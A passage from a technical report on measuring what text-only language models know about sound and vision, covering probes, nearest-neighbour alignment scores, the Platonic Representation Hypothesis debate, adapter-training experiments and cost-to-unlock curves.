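where the sum runs over recordings a′ of other objects, chosen at random, and τ is a constant. The first term falls as the name moves closer to its own recording, and the second falls as it moves away from the others. This method is called contrastive training.

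The recordings came from FSD50K, a public collection of about 50,000 labelled clips. Ngo and Kim took the 100 most common kinds of sound, trained the probe on 70, and tested it on the other 30. They repeated this with five random splits. For each test clip, the probe ranked 144 names, and an answer counted as correct if the right name was in the top three. Random guessing would be correct 2.08% of the time (3/144).

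Testing a linear probe on new objects is essential. If each name has a vector of several hundred numbers, the probe can fit 70 names to any 70 targets, even scrambled ones, as long as no name's vector is a linear combination of the others. Accuracy on the training objects was above 97% for most kinds of sound, but this is almost no evidence about the language model.

The table covers two of the language models with each audio model. The last two columns show results for control tasks, an idea Ngo and Kim took from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Ngo and Kim shuffled the text vectors among the names in one task and used an untrained, randomly initialised model in the other.

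| Audio model | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA 7B | GPT-2 XL, shuffled | GPT-2 XL, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | 10% | 9% | 2% | 3% |
| AudioMAE, fine-tuned on sound labels | 13% | 13% | 1% | 3% |
| PaSST | 25% | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| PANN | 6% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The controls stay close to chance, so the probe could not have produced the 25% without information from the trained language model, but it is less clear what that information is. If a model knew only that a harmonica is a musical instrument, and the list of names included twelve instruments, picking three of the twelve at random would succeed 25% of the time without any knowledge of how a harmonica sounds.

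The individual results fit this explanation fairly well. In one split with GPT-2 XL and PaSST, the probe put "female speech" in the top three for 98% of the clips. The closest training name was "male speech", which shares a word with it. Even GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, scored 21% with PaSST. Blind participants inferred an animal's shape from its kind in much the same way. A stricter test would make the probe choose among names from one family, such as harmonica, organ and flute.

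The score also depends heavily on the audio model, varying by a factor of four within each column even though the language model is the same. PaSST was trained on FSD50K's labels, including those of the 30 test objects, so it had already learned to sort these clips into human categories. AudioMAE in its basic form learned from recordings without labels, so its 10% better indicates how closely a language model's vectors match the sounds themselves.

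### Counting shared neighbours

The second method needs no training. The researcher gives n pictures to an image model and their n captions to a language model. For each item i, let Aₖ(i) be the k items closest to it according to the first model, and Bₖ(i) the k closest according to the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

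m = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

In this invented example with five items and k = 2, the image model groups things mainly by appearance, and the language model groups them mainly by kind.

| Item | Image model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball, lemon | Lemon, banana | 1 of 2 |
| Basketball | Orange, tennis ball | Tennis ball, orange | 2 of 2 |
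| Lemon | Tennis ball, banana | Orange, banana | 1 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon, basketball | Basketball, orange | 1 of 2 |
| Banana | Lemon, tennis ball | Lemon, orange | 1 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each neighbour on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of appearing on an unrelated list, which is 2/4 = 0.5 here. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01.

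### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that models of different modalities are becoming alike. They compared language models from three families with several kinds of image models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and setting k to 10. Because nobody knew which layers would correspond, they tried every pair and kept the highest score.

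Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the image models. Agreement was highest with CLIP, as expected for an image model trained on captions, but the trend also held for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", whatever data they learn from.

Their theoretical argument starts from how often events occur together. The pointwise mutual information of two events is

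PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If two events each occur in 10% of scenes and occur together in 3%, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1, while independent events have a PMI of zero. Huh and colleagues show that certain contrastive methods learn vectors whose similarities match these values, up to a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures occur together as often as the descriptions do, so a model trained on the pictures would learn the same similarities as one trained on the descriptions.

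Researchers estimated how often pairs of colours appear close together in small photographs, and separately took vectors for 20 colour names from language models. Both methods produced an arrangement of colours similar to the one people perceive. This may help explain how GPT-3.5 could judge the similarity of colours from text.

However, real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Thousands of different photographs fit the caption "a red car", and no photograph shows a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps may limit convergence. They also leave open how to interpret their highest score, 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. That score is about 16 times the chance level, but a perfect match would score 1.

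### Recalibrating the score

Some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Larger models have longer vectors, and long vectors can appear related by chance when there are few items to compare. In the comparison of language and image models, some vectors had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures. Larger models also have more layers, so a search for the best pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

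Their correction is a control task for similarity scores. They shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, repeat the whole calculation, including the search over layers, and do this many times. Let c be the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

s′ = max[(s − c) / (1 − c), 0]

A raw score of 0.50 shrinks to 0.17 if shuffled captions can reach 0.40, whereas a raw score of 0.16 barely changes, to 0.14, if they reach only 0.02. (These thresholds are invented.)

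Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They propose that models are converging only on which items are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the neighbour measure.

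*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score covers only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all items and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that both trees contain. This measure covers the whole set but ignores the lengths of the links. The similarity it found also remained after calibration, and it generally rose with the models' capacity.

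When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, agreement weakened. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. With τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model as in the other still counts for half. With τ = 0.01, even a 10% difference reduces the weight to less than 0.0001. Few independently trained models could pass such a strict test, so the weak agreement at that setting is unsurprising. The more useful result is that relations between items match better than distances do, both among close neighbours and across the whole set.

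### Repeating the test on millions of pictures

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. Two models could agree on those and still disagree about which cars look alike. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Most of the matches remaining in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

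The size of the larger collections alone can't explain this drop, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on them. Text and image models also found better neighbours in these collections, but they didn't find the same ones. Given a captioned photograph of a car, the image model might pick a photograph of another car at the same angle, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection's size, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Text and image models therefore agree on broad categories, and the original test, which used ten neighbours out of 1,024, measured little beyond that broad agreement.

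The tendency of stronger language models to agree more with vision models also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Among a million items with k = 10, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues also tested recent models in the original set-up. When they ranked the models by reasoning benchmarks, agreement was lower than Huh and colleagues' results would predict, though the trend partly continued when they used older tests of predicting text. In a smaller experiment with sound, stronger language models did not agree more with an audio model, perhaps because the captions were so short.

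Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet. They measured agreement between two models by correlating the distances each model gave between every pair of items. Agreement between text and image models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, at only 51–58% of the agreement between image models. Within single ImageNet categories, the figure was 77–85%. This higher figure does not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that the two kinds of model differ mainly in fine detail, and suggests that they also arrange the categories differently relative to one another.

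None of these scores can settle what a vector represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents dogs or "dogs or foxes at dusk". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different modalities align but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality. An evaluator mainly needs to know which tasks the shared structure makes possible, which doesn't require resolving that dispute. Agreement on broad categories, for example, would not be enough for a task that depends on exact shape.

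### Asking a model to see or hear

The studies of convergence treat a model's representation of a caption as fixed. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that a prompt can change it. Isola and Cheung also helped propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The team used Qwen3 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, which they describe as trained only on text. They gave the model a caption and asked it to imagine seeing the scene, to imagine hearing it, or simply to imagine it. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its vectors over those tokens.

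Telling the model to see moved its neighbours closer to DINOv2's and further from those of BEATs, a sound model. Telling it to hear did the opposite. For example, one caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. Without a sensory instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see it, the model listed the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the neighbours were other foods.

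Wang and colleagues show the size of this shift only in graphs, but they give figures for two related effects. First, they drew an axis from the average vector under "hear" to the average under "see". For the largest model, a randomly chosen "see" vector lay further along this axis than a randomly chosen "hear" vector 97% of the time with Wikipedia captions, and almost always with captions of sounds. This is a large difference between two kinds of text, but text about colours will differ from text about noises in any case, and the difference does not measure closeness to an image model. The researchers also appear to have drawn the axis from the same vectors they then sorted, which tends to exaggerate the separation.

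The second effect is much smaller. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures, using captions written by a vision-language model. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers. Some of the gain may have come from the sensory prompt making the model more willing to go beyond the caption, rather than from imagery. For example, one question asked whether a winter scene with skaters existed as a painting. Under the neutral prompt, which said to use the caption, the model answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. Under the sensory prompt, it recalled a Dutch painter known for such scenes and answered yes.

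Further tests show that the neighbour effect comes from what the model writes. Replacing the sensory words in the new text with neutral ones lowered agreement with both the image and the sound model. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered agreement, so the details have to suit the scene. When the model read the prompt but wrote nothing, the sensory instruction lowered agreement. Longer answers helped up to 256 tokens, but at 512 the model could drift off the subject.

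The simplest explanation is that the model recalls how things look, writes it down, and then represents the more visual description it has written. This is still evidence of knowledge, because the model supplied the details itself. An evaluator who records only the model's initial representation of a caption will therefore miss information that a short piece of writing would bring out.

### What a probe can tell an evaluator

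A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's vectors, but not that the model can use it. Ngo and Kim's probe learned from thousands of recordings how to connect sounds to names. GPT-2 XL has no such connection of its own and could not identify a harmonica from a recording. Huh and colleagues similarly point out that a language model whose vectors match an image model's still can't process raw pixels.

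An evaluator can test whether a model uses the information by changing it and checking whether the model's answers change. Suppose a probe has found a direction in the vectors that separates plucked instruments from struck ones. The evaluator could shift the vector for "harp" along that direction, toward the struck instruments, while the model reads, then ask how someone plays a harp. If the answer changes from plucking to striking, and shifts of the same size in random directions don't have that effect, the model probably relies on the information. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found a pattern that the model doesn't use to answer.

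Unused information can still matter for safety, because someone could make it usable. Huh and colleagues argue that aligned representations should make it easy to connect a language model to a new modality, and Han and colleagues have studied which kinds of text prepare a model to learn vision. An evaluator who finds relevant unused information therefore has a reason to test the model after fine-tuning or with an adapter. An adapter is a small trained component that feeds data of a new modality into an existing model.

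A failed probe is much harder to interpret. An evaluator who had tried GPT-2 XL only with PANN would have recorded 6%, but PaSST gave 25%. Huh and colleagues found strong agreement when they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a caption, but not when they used only the last token's vector. A more complex probe doesn't reliably help. When Ngo and Kim made theirs non-linear, its average score with PaSST fell from 20% to 16%, possibly because it overfitted the 70 training objects.

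Besides using shuffled names and untrained models to guard against false success, an evaluator needs a control against false failure. As with automated judges, one option is to test the probe on known material, in this case a model that certainly has the information. CLAP, for instance, learned from recordings paired with descriptions, so its text vectors should contain a good deal about sound. If the probe fails on CLAP too, the problem is in the probe.

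Even a convincing negative result applies only to the layers, prompts and kinds of probe that the evaluator tried. Koepke and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave alike even when their internal representations differ, so low agreement with an image model doesn't prove that a language model lacks a visual skill. Probing also requires a model's internal vectors, which outsiders can get for open-weight models but usually not for the strongest commercial ones. Only the developer, or an evaluator working with the developer, can run these tests on models whose vectors aren't available to outsiders.

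## Training experiments: how little data unlocks a new modality

A probe may find information in a model's vectors that the model can't use until someone connects the model to a new kind of input. In training experiments, researchers make that connection by training a language model on a limited amount of data from a new modality, then measure what it can do. If a little data is enough, the model probably already had much of what the task requires. If it needs as much data as a model that starts from random parameters, its training on text contributed little.

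### Training only the connection

The usual design has three parts. An encoder g, which has already learned from images or recordings, turns an input x into a list of vectors. An adapter P converts each of them into a vector of the length that the language model uses for a token. The language model f then reads the converted vectors together with a question q and gives each possible answer a the probability

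p(a | x, q) = f(a | P(g(x)), q)

Researchers freeze g and f, leaving their parameters unchanged, and train only P to make the correct answers more probable. Anything f contributes to the task must therefore come from its earlier training.

A good score can still have other causes. The language model may answer from the question alone, which a baseline without the picture would reveal. The encoder may have been trained on captions, in which case it already sorts pictures into named categories. The adapter may also have learned the task itself, particularly if it is large. Fine-tuning the language model as well usually raises the score, but makes it harder to tell what the model could already do.

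### Frozen text models on bits, pictures and proteins

An early version of the design had no encoder. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the layers that contain nearly all the parameters of GPT-2, a text model from OpenAI. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer and a few small sets of parameters in between. For photographs, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the model's 124 million.

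The researchers tested the frozen model on seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested lists of operations (ListOps), recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), sorting small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10) and predicting how a protein folds. It did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. They suggested that training on text produces computation that works in any modality.

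Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) replied in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the original experiments used 0.001 for six of the seven tasks. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and kept the best one for each version of the model. The last column of the table covers a harder form of CIFAR-10, in which the model receives a grey picture one pixel at a time.

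| Version of GPT-2 | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, mostly frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Trained on text, mostly frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random parameters, all trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Trained on text, all trained | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Training the whole model now beat freezing it on every task. The original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point at which the unfrozen versions broke down, so it had favoured the frozen ones. On ListOps, the ranking of the four versions changed with almost every learning rate the team tried. The team also found that the original software had cut long ListOps problems short and dropped the closing brackets, which made those problems impossible to solve.

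Training on text still raised the score on the pixel-by-pixel task by 5.8 points, even when all of the model's weights could change, but it made no clear difference on ListOps or ordinary CIFAR-10.

For an evaluator, the most important result is that the same mostly frozen GPT-2 scored 38.6% on the pixel-by-pixel task in the original experiments and 54.7% in the repetition. Other training details differed too, but the model's knowledge from text was identical. Measured transfer therefore depends on the effort put into training, and a report that a model failed to learn a modality means little unless it states which settings the researchers tried.

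### One matrix between pictures and text

An adapter with several layers can do a lot of computation of its own. To limit this, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) reduced the adapter to a single linear layer. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and combine the image model's vectors but can't do much else, so it will only work if the image and language models already represent things in similar ways.

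The experiment used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained the adapter on captioned pictures. It compared encoders trained with different amounts of language supervision. In the table, the caption score measures overlap with captions written by people, and the question score is for prompts with four worked examples.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Caption score | Questions | Animals named correctly |
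|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind baseline) | — | — | 37.0% | — |
| NF-ResNet, random parameters | Nothing | 5.0 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 18.9 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | Images with category labels | 28.5 | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 43.9 | 40.3% | 59% |

BEIT is the most informative case because it was trained without words or labels. With BEIT, GPT-J rarely named the right animal, but its wrong answers were about as close to the truth as its wrong answers with CLIP. GPT-J picked up broad properties from BEIT but mostly missed exact names, which fits the finding from nearest-neighbour scores that text and image models agree mainly on broad categories.

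The missing names may be due to BEIT's vectors rather than GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues trained classifiers directly on those vectors and found less information about exact categories than in the other encoders' vectors. Fine-tuning BEIT to classify images raised its caption score from 18.9 to 45.3, with GPT-J still frozen.

The question-answering scores are less impressive than the captions. Even CLIP gained only 3.3 points over the blind baseline. Captions can overstate what a model perceives. For example, a model that recognises a beach may add that someone is building a sandcastle only because captions about beaches often mention one.

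### The same design with 743 billion parameters

GLM-5.2, the model that drew such good pelicans, is one of the few very large models still built without vision. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected it to an image encoder through an adapter with 50 million parameters. They trained the adapter on 131,072 conversations about images, and then by reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems shown as pictures. They kept the language model's 743 billion parameters frozen.

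| Test | Blind | With images |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with pictures) | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, tasks with one image | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, tasks with several images | 37.8% | 39.6% |

On MMMU-Pro, seeing the images let the model answer about a quarter of the questions it could not answer without them. The gain on tasks with several images is within the margin of error. The model gave no readable answer in 44.5% of attempts at these tasks, perhaps because every training conversation had used a single image.

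Lee and colleagues then gave the adapter 1,000 further examples of one task, finding the same point in two pictures. Accuracy on that task rose from 26.2% to 56.4% under a slightly different scoring method that put both pictures into one image. An evaluator who had stopped at 131,072 conversations might have reported that GLM-5.2 could not compare images, when less than 1% more data was enough to teach it one such comparison. Accuracy improved less on other tasks, such as choosing the missing piece of a picture, where it rose from 50.7% to 56.7%.

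The team also tested where recognition happens. A simple probe on the adapter's output could already separate objects from their background almost perfectly, and GLM-5.2's 78 layers improved the separation very little. The encoder and adapter evidently supply concepts such as "dog", while the language model puts them into words and reasons about them. The experiment therefore shows how easily a text model can use visual input, but not that the model had learned from text how to recognise a dog.

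### Which text prepares a model to see

Unlike these experiments, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) varied the text its language models learned from, in more than 100 controlled runs that took 500,000 GPU-hours. The researchers trained the models from scratch on text they had chosen, which avoids the doubt about GPT-4's training data. The standard model had 3 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens.

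Each model then went through the same visual training. The team first fitted an adapter using a million captioned images, then fine-tuned the combined model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with images. They tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about images, questions that require scientific or mathematical knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging depth.

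Han and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a single source, to compare kinds of text. The models that scored highest on the vision-centric tasks, above 42%, were trained either on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art or food. Training on web pages gave the best results on general questions and on reading text and charts.

A single source can contain both reasoning and description, so the researchers also sorted text by content. They had a language model label short passages in a pool of about 300 billion tokens, then varied the share of each kind of passage from 0% to 100% while keeping the total text constant. Average visual performance kept improving until reasoning text made up 75% of the mixture. Descriptions of the visible world helped a good deal at first, but the benefit levelled off once they made up a small share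 of the mixture.

The team then tried 30 combinations of the two kinds. The best, with about 60% reasoning and 15% description, averaged 32.7%, while the worst averaged 30.7%. They trained each combination only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance, and 60% and 15% are at best rough estimates of the ideal proportions. The advantage persisted in a larger test with two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on more reasoning text scored 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on a mixture chosen for language tasks.

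#### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues argue that what a model learns about vision from text has at least two separate components, perception and reasoning. Across 105 models, scores on general questions tended to rise with scores on text and charts (a rank correlation of 0.37), and knowledge scores tended to rise with vision-centric scores (0.33). Scores in one pair had very weak or slightly negative correlations with scores in the other. The correlations alone are weak evidence for the division, because the figures are modest and counting objects requires perception as well as reasoning.

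Two other experiments support the claim better. When the team tried three different image encoders, more reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores with all of them, but the perception scores followed a different pattern with each encoder. When the team removed the perception examples from the visual training, the general and text-and-chart scores fell most. Removing the reasoning examples lowered scores less, but the comparison is uneven because there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 600,000 reasoning ones.

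Text did affect perception somewhat. In a separate test of whether an object is in a picture, the model trained on web pages did best, especially with small and medium-sized objects. The researchers suggest this is because varied text mentions many minor details of scenes.

Reasoning improved, but from a very low level. The researchers asked the models for explanations and had another language model judge them. It rated 4.5% of the explanations logically sound when the training text contained no code reasoning, and 9.5% when the training text was all code reasoning.

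#### Visual training without pictures

The same study also gives reason for caution about visual benchmarks. Han and colleagues first trained models on the questions and answers without the pictures, then gave them the normal visual training, a method they call blind visual instruction tuning. This raised the overall scores of the two larger models from 37.3% to 38.2% and from 38.6% to 39.6%. Knowledge scores rose by about two points, while scores for reading text and charts, where answers are hard to guess, fell by about one.

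The extra stage teaches the format of the questions and how to answer some of them without seeing the picture. It helps about two thirds as much as the better text mixture does. The average scores don't subtract a blind baseline, so some of the benefit of reasoning text may also come from better guessing. The researchers advise against making the method standard practice, because it encourages models to answer questions about pictures that aren't there.

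#### Predicting visual ability from text

An evaluator can therefore predict a model's visual abilities only roughly from its text training data. If a developer increases the share of code and mathematics in that data, the evaluator can expect somewhat better visual reasoning once someone attaches a vision encoder. Perception is harder to predict because it depends more on the encoder and the visual training.

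A developer trying to keep visual ability low by filtering out descriptions would probably have to remove nearly all of them, and would still leave in the code and mathematics that help with reasoning. The sizes of these effects may differ in larger models, since 30 billion tokens is about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V4 Flash.

### Predicting hearing from text

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction directly for sound in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*. They wrote AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 four-option questions about sound, music, speech and recording technology, and tested 12 open-weight language models on it. They then attached the same audio encoder to eight of the models and trained only the adapter, using 877 hours of recordings. MMAU and MMAR are existing sets of questions about recordings. In the last column, the models read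 Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions of the MMAR recordings instead of receiving the audio.

| Model | AKB-2000 (text) | MMAU (sound) | MMAR (sound) | MMAR (descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 86.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.1% | 66.2% | 52.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 62.9% | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7% | 66.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.0% | 61.7% | 53.0% | 62.0% |
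| Phi-4-mini 4B | 70.0% | 61.0% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 69.1% | 56.9% | 44.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 56.4% | 47.7% | 51.6% |

Correlations between the text-only scores and the scores with sound ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Lu and colleagues conclude that a cheap text test can help developers choose a language model before they pay for audio training. That advice is reasonable, but the correlations are based on only eight models. The correlation between AKB-2000 and MMAU scores is about 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.95.

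Individual predictions can fail badly. Phi-4 14B beat Phi-4-mini by 16 points on the text questions but by only 0.1 points on MMAU. The two tests with sound correlated at only 0.40, and Qwen2.5 7B was the best model on one but mediocre on the other. Predictions were best for speech, where scores from descriptions and scores from sound correlated at 0.81. They were weaker for music and other sounds, which made up less of the training data.

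It is also unclear whether knowledge of sound specifically predicts success. Models that did better on AKB-2000 overall generally did better in all six of its categories, which the researchers take as a sign of general language ability. An ordinary knowledge test might therefore have predicted the results just as well.

Phonetics was the weakest category for nearly every model. On questions about rhyme, the 12 models averaged 48.7%, where chance is 25%. Phonetics scores ranged from 39% for Llama 2 7B to 79% for Phi-4 14B, so better language models had learned much more. Lu and colleagues call the weakness in phonetics a fundamental limitation of training on text, which seems too strong given this range.

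All eight models did better on MMAR with written descriptions than with sound, by 4 to 14 points. The descriptions required no training, although they relied on Gemini to process the audio. An evaluator who measured only how well a model learns to use an adapter would have underestimated what someone could do by pairing that model with a second one.

### Choosing a name and producing it

Most of these tests are multiple choice, which can make transfer look more complete than it is. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*. They taught invented names for 56 three-dimensional objects to BAGEL, a model that can both draw pictures and answer questions about them. In some runs it learned only to draw an object from its name, and in others only to name an object from its picture. They then tested each trained model on the other task.

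The researchers tested naming in two ways. In the matching test, the model chose among four names in the prompt. In the naming test, the prompt contained no names, and they compared the probabilities the model gave to eight possible names as continuations of "This is a". They also recorded how often the first token of the right name was the most probable. The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

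| Treatment | Matching (chance 0.250) | Naming (chance 0.125) | First piece of name (chance 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Training to draw | 0.600 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Edit at layer 7 | 0.900 | 0.266 | 0.125 |
| Training to name | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.922 |

The edit at layer 7 turned the vector for an invented name towards the average vector for pictures of that object while the model was reading the name. It changed none of the model's parameters. Matching rose from 0.254 to 0.900, but naming without candidates stayed poor, and prediction of the first piece of the name stayed at chance.

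Matching a picture to one of four names is easier than producing the name, because the prompt includes the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the picture's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the right name and 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 with the other three. The model only has to pick the largest, even if many words that aren't on the list would score 0.35. It can also succeed by ruling out the three wrong names. To produce the name, it has to find the right word without a list to choose from.

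The usual corrections don't solve this problem. One of them, which Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) use in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, removes the effect of lucky guesses from an accuracy a on questions with k options:

a′ = (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

For a = 0.900 and k = 4, the result is 0.867, still far above what the model could score without the list of options. Nobody can guess an invented name without the picture, so a blind baseline doesn't help either, and the evaluator has to remove the options.

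Matching can still be useful. The same edit enabled BAGEL to draw the objects, and a separate image model picked the right object from 24 options in 58% of cases, compared with 4% before the edit. Someone with a shortlist of candidates may need only a model that can choose among them. An evaluator should therefore report matching and production separately, and decide which one the task of concern requires.

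Transfer from new text to pictures can also fail almost completely. Colasurdo and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, another model that both reads and draws pictures, on Welsh text. Its perplexity on Welsh, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 40.7 to 9.6, but the training closed only 3% of the gap between its drawings from Welsh prompts and those from English ones. The model also did no better than chance on 28 Welsh questions about pictures, though a test this small could easily miss a modest improvement. Showing that a model has learned something as text therefore doesn't show that it can use it in pictures, even when the same parameters handle both.

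### The cost-to-unlock curve

Most of these experiments measure ability after one fixed amount of training. A cost-to-unlock curve plots ability against the amount of data or computing that someone adds. As before, s(e) is the score under elicitation method e. If E(c) is the set of methods that cost at most c, including training, the curve is

A(c) = max s(e) over all e in E(c)

and the cost of reaching a level t is the smallest c for which A(c) ≥ t. The curve can't fall, because a larger budget still allows every cheaper method.

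The following numbers are invented. They describe a text-only model that learns to answer questions about a new kind of sensor. The blind baseline is 30%.

| Labelled examples added | Simple adapter | Better method | Curve so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 30% | 39% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 55% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 69% | 71% |

If the level of concern is 50%, an evaluator who tried only the simple adapter would estimate that reaching it takes between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. With the better method, 1,000 are more than enough. Every measured curve therefore gives a lower limit on the model's ability and an upper limit on the number of examples it needs. A steep rise at the start suggests a latent capability, which is also why evaluators use fine-tuning to recover abilities that a model has hidden.

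Real curves depend on the method in much the same way. In *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen Llama 3.1 8B to encoders for satellite images, galaxies, motion sensors and molecules, using anywhere from 32 examples to the full datasets. Their method trains an extra network on images, sound and video to generate adapters. The network then needs only a few examples of a new modality to produce an adapter for it. With 32 molecules, the method described other molecules about as well as the best rival method did with 512, but the rival overtook it at around 10,000 molecules.

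Extending a curve beyond the measured points is risky. When Lee and colleagues trained adapters for the smaller Qwen3 models, the error stopped improving for a long stretch and then fell sharply. The drop came after about 700 training steps for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose error fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps, and after about 1,100 steps for the 32-billion-parameter model. An evaluator who stopped at step 600 would have seen a flat line and might have taken it for the limit of the model's ability.

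A second curve, for a model with the same design but random parameters, would help show how much of the ability came from text. Rothermel and colleagues compared two such models on two tasks, using one amount of training data for each task. On ordinary CIFAR-10, GPT-2 did no better than the random model when all the parameters could change, so it learned the task from the photographs. On the pixel-by-pixel version, its earlier training on text gave it an advantage.

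The answer also depends on whether the training behind reused components counts. Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations, but they took their encoder from Kimi K2.6, a model that already had vision, and started their adapter from a converted copy of Kimi's. Researchers studying what GLM-5.2 learned from text should count the training behind both. To judge what an outsider could do with GLM-5.2's published weights, they should leave out anything the outsider could download and measure the curve again when a better encoder appears.

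## Proteins and robots: tests with physical results

Nobody knows whether a new protein designed by a model works until a laboratory makes and measures it. This differs from a question about a picture, where the evaluator already knows the right answer. The laboratory result is strong evidence about the protein but weaker evidence about the model, because people and specialised software often do much of the work between the model's text and the laboratory test.

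### Writing a protein as text

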